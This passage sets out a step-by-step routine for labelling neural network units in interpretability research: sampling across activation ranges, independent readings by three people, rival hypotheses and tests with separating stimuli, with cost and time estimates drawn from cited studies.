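The group should start by sampling examples from the whole range of activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that, in a language model, the activations for different concepts in the same neuron form separate bell curves with limited overlap. The top of the range may therefore show only one concept. Suppose a second concept accounts for half of the examples in one of five activation bands, and for none elsewhere. Six random examples from each band would include it about 98% of the time, while the top nine could include it only if it were in the top band. *DUNE* (2026) suggests the simpler method of taking more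 of the top examples, which also covers a wider range of activations. Sampling from the whole range takes almost no computing, but labellers must look at 30 pictures instead of nine. The main weakness of this sampling is that weak activations are often noise, which can make labels too broad. It also can't show a facet that is missing from the dataset.

Next, three people should write their readings separately, each working through the units in a different order so that they don't share the same context. They should look at the examples before they see any suggestion from an AI or a colleague. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one expert read the AI's suggested themes first. For one unit, this expert searched the examples for the theme "missing", found few matches and rejected the labels, but later realised that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed it. The expert reversed three such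 judgements. The two experts who started from the examples did not show this effect.

If each of three readers independently has a one in three chance of noticing the second reading, at least one of them will notice it 70% of the time. This step's main weakness is that the chances won't be fully independent in practice, because some readings are hard for everybody to see. One of Kim's experts remarked that surface patterns in text were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

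The same study gives only weak evidence for pooling readers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with a reference set, the three experts together scored 0.62 and each alone scored about 0.4. But the individual scores included a program's poor guesses about units the expert had not inspected, which it based on the expert's other judgements. The judgements that the experts made by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65, so the group did no better than its members. Pooling helped mostly by replacing the program's guesses, for a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority votes added nine. A majority vote would also be the wrong way to combine people when looking for second readings, because it removes whatever only one of them noticed.

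The experts took between half a minute and just over a minute per judgement and earned $70 an hour. At a minute each, three readings of a unit cost about $3.50.

Each reader should then write down a rival reading that fits the same examples, and name an input for which the two readings predict different responses. This takes perhaps two more minutes per reader. Leavitt and Morcos recommend something similar for interpretability research in general: their model of a strong hypothesis includes a competing hypothesis and experiments that can distinguish the two.

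People who have to write a rival reading will write one even if the unit has only one reading, so this step is useful only if somebody then tests the rivals. Suppose that 30 of 100 units have a second reading, and that the written rivals include it for 18 of them. The other 82 rivals are inventions. Adding all 100 rivals to the labels would make the labels much worse. If later tests pass 15 of the 18 real rivals and wrongly pass 4 of the 82 inventions, 15 of the 19 rivals that pass are real.

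The tests should use several separating stimuli for each rival reading, meaning inputs that fit that reading but not the other, and a matched set of inputs that fit neither. Han and colleagues give an example from text, in which Neuronpedia's label for one unit was about locks and synchronisation in computer code. SAGE tried the sentence "He turned the lock on the door". The unit did not activate, which ruled out the reading that it responds to the word "lock" in general.

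A researcher can change one thing in an image and leave the rest alone. An article from MIT describes a unit for which MAIA's candidate explanations were facial expressions, chins and neckties. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the activation. This is good evidence for neckties, but it doesn't rule out chins, because the face had a chin in both pictures. Testing a picture of a bow tie on a table and one of a face with a bare neck would separate the two explanations.

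Testing takes the longest of the steps, at perhaps ten minutes per unit. It can fail if the pictures don't show what the researcher asked for. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that their image tools sometimes didn't make the requested change, and they told MAIA to ask for a replacement, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie, because removals were less reliable. A person therefore has to check the images. An invented rival can also pass if its test images happen to contain the real pattern, for example if the pictures for "round white objects" show baseballs.

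Finally, the group should merge readings that predict the same responses, then report every reading that survives, along with the rivals that failed and the inputs that ruled them out. For example, NeuronScope, the method from Liu and colleagues, gives one neuron two readings. One is the word "common" when it describes traits that several things share, and the other is explicit references to shared features or common traits. They differ only for sentences that describe a shared trait without using the word "common", so a researcher who hasn't tried such a sentence has no reason to list both. This step takes a couple of minutes, but a longer entry is less convenient than a three-word label, and people who browse a database may read only the first reading.

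The routine takes about 20 minutes per unit. This is comparable to the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, whose participants needed 25 minutes on average for two units, including a task of predicting the units' responses. At 20 minutes each, the 7,680 directions of one large SAE would take more than 2,500 hours. A group could have an AI do most of the reading and testing, or keep the full routine for the few units on which a conclusion depends.
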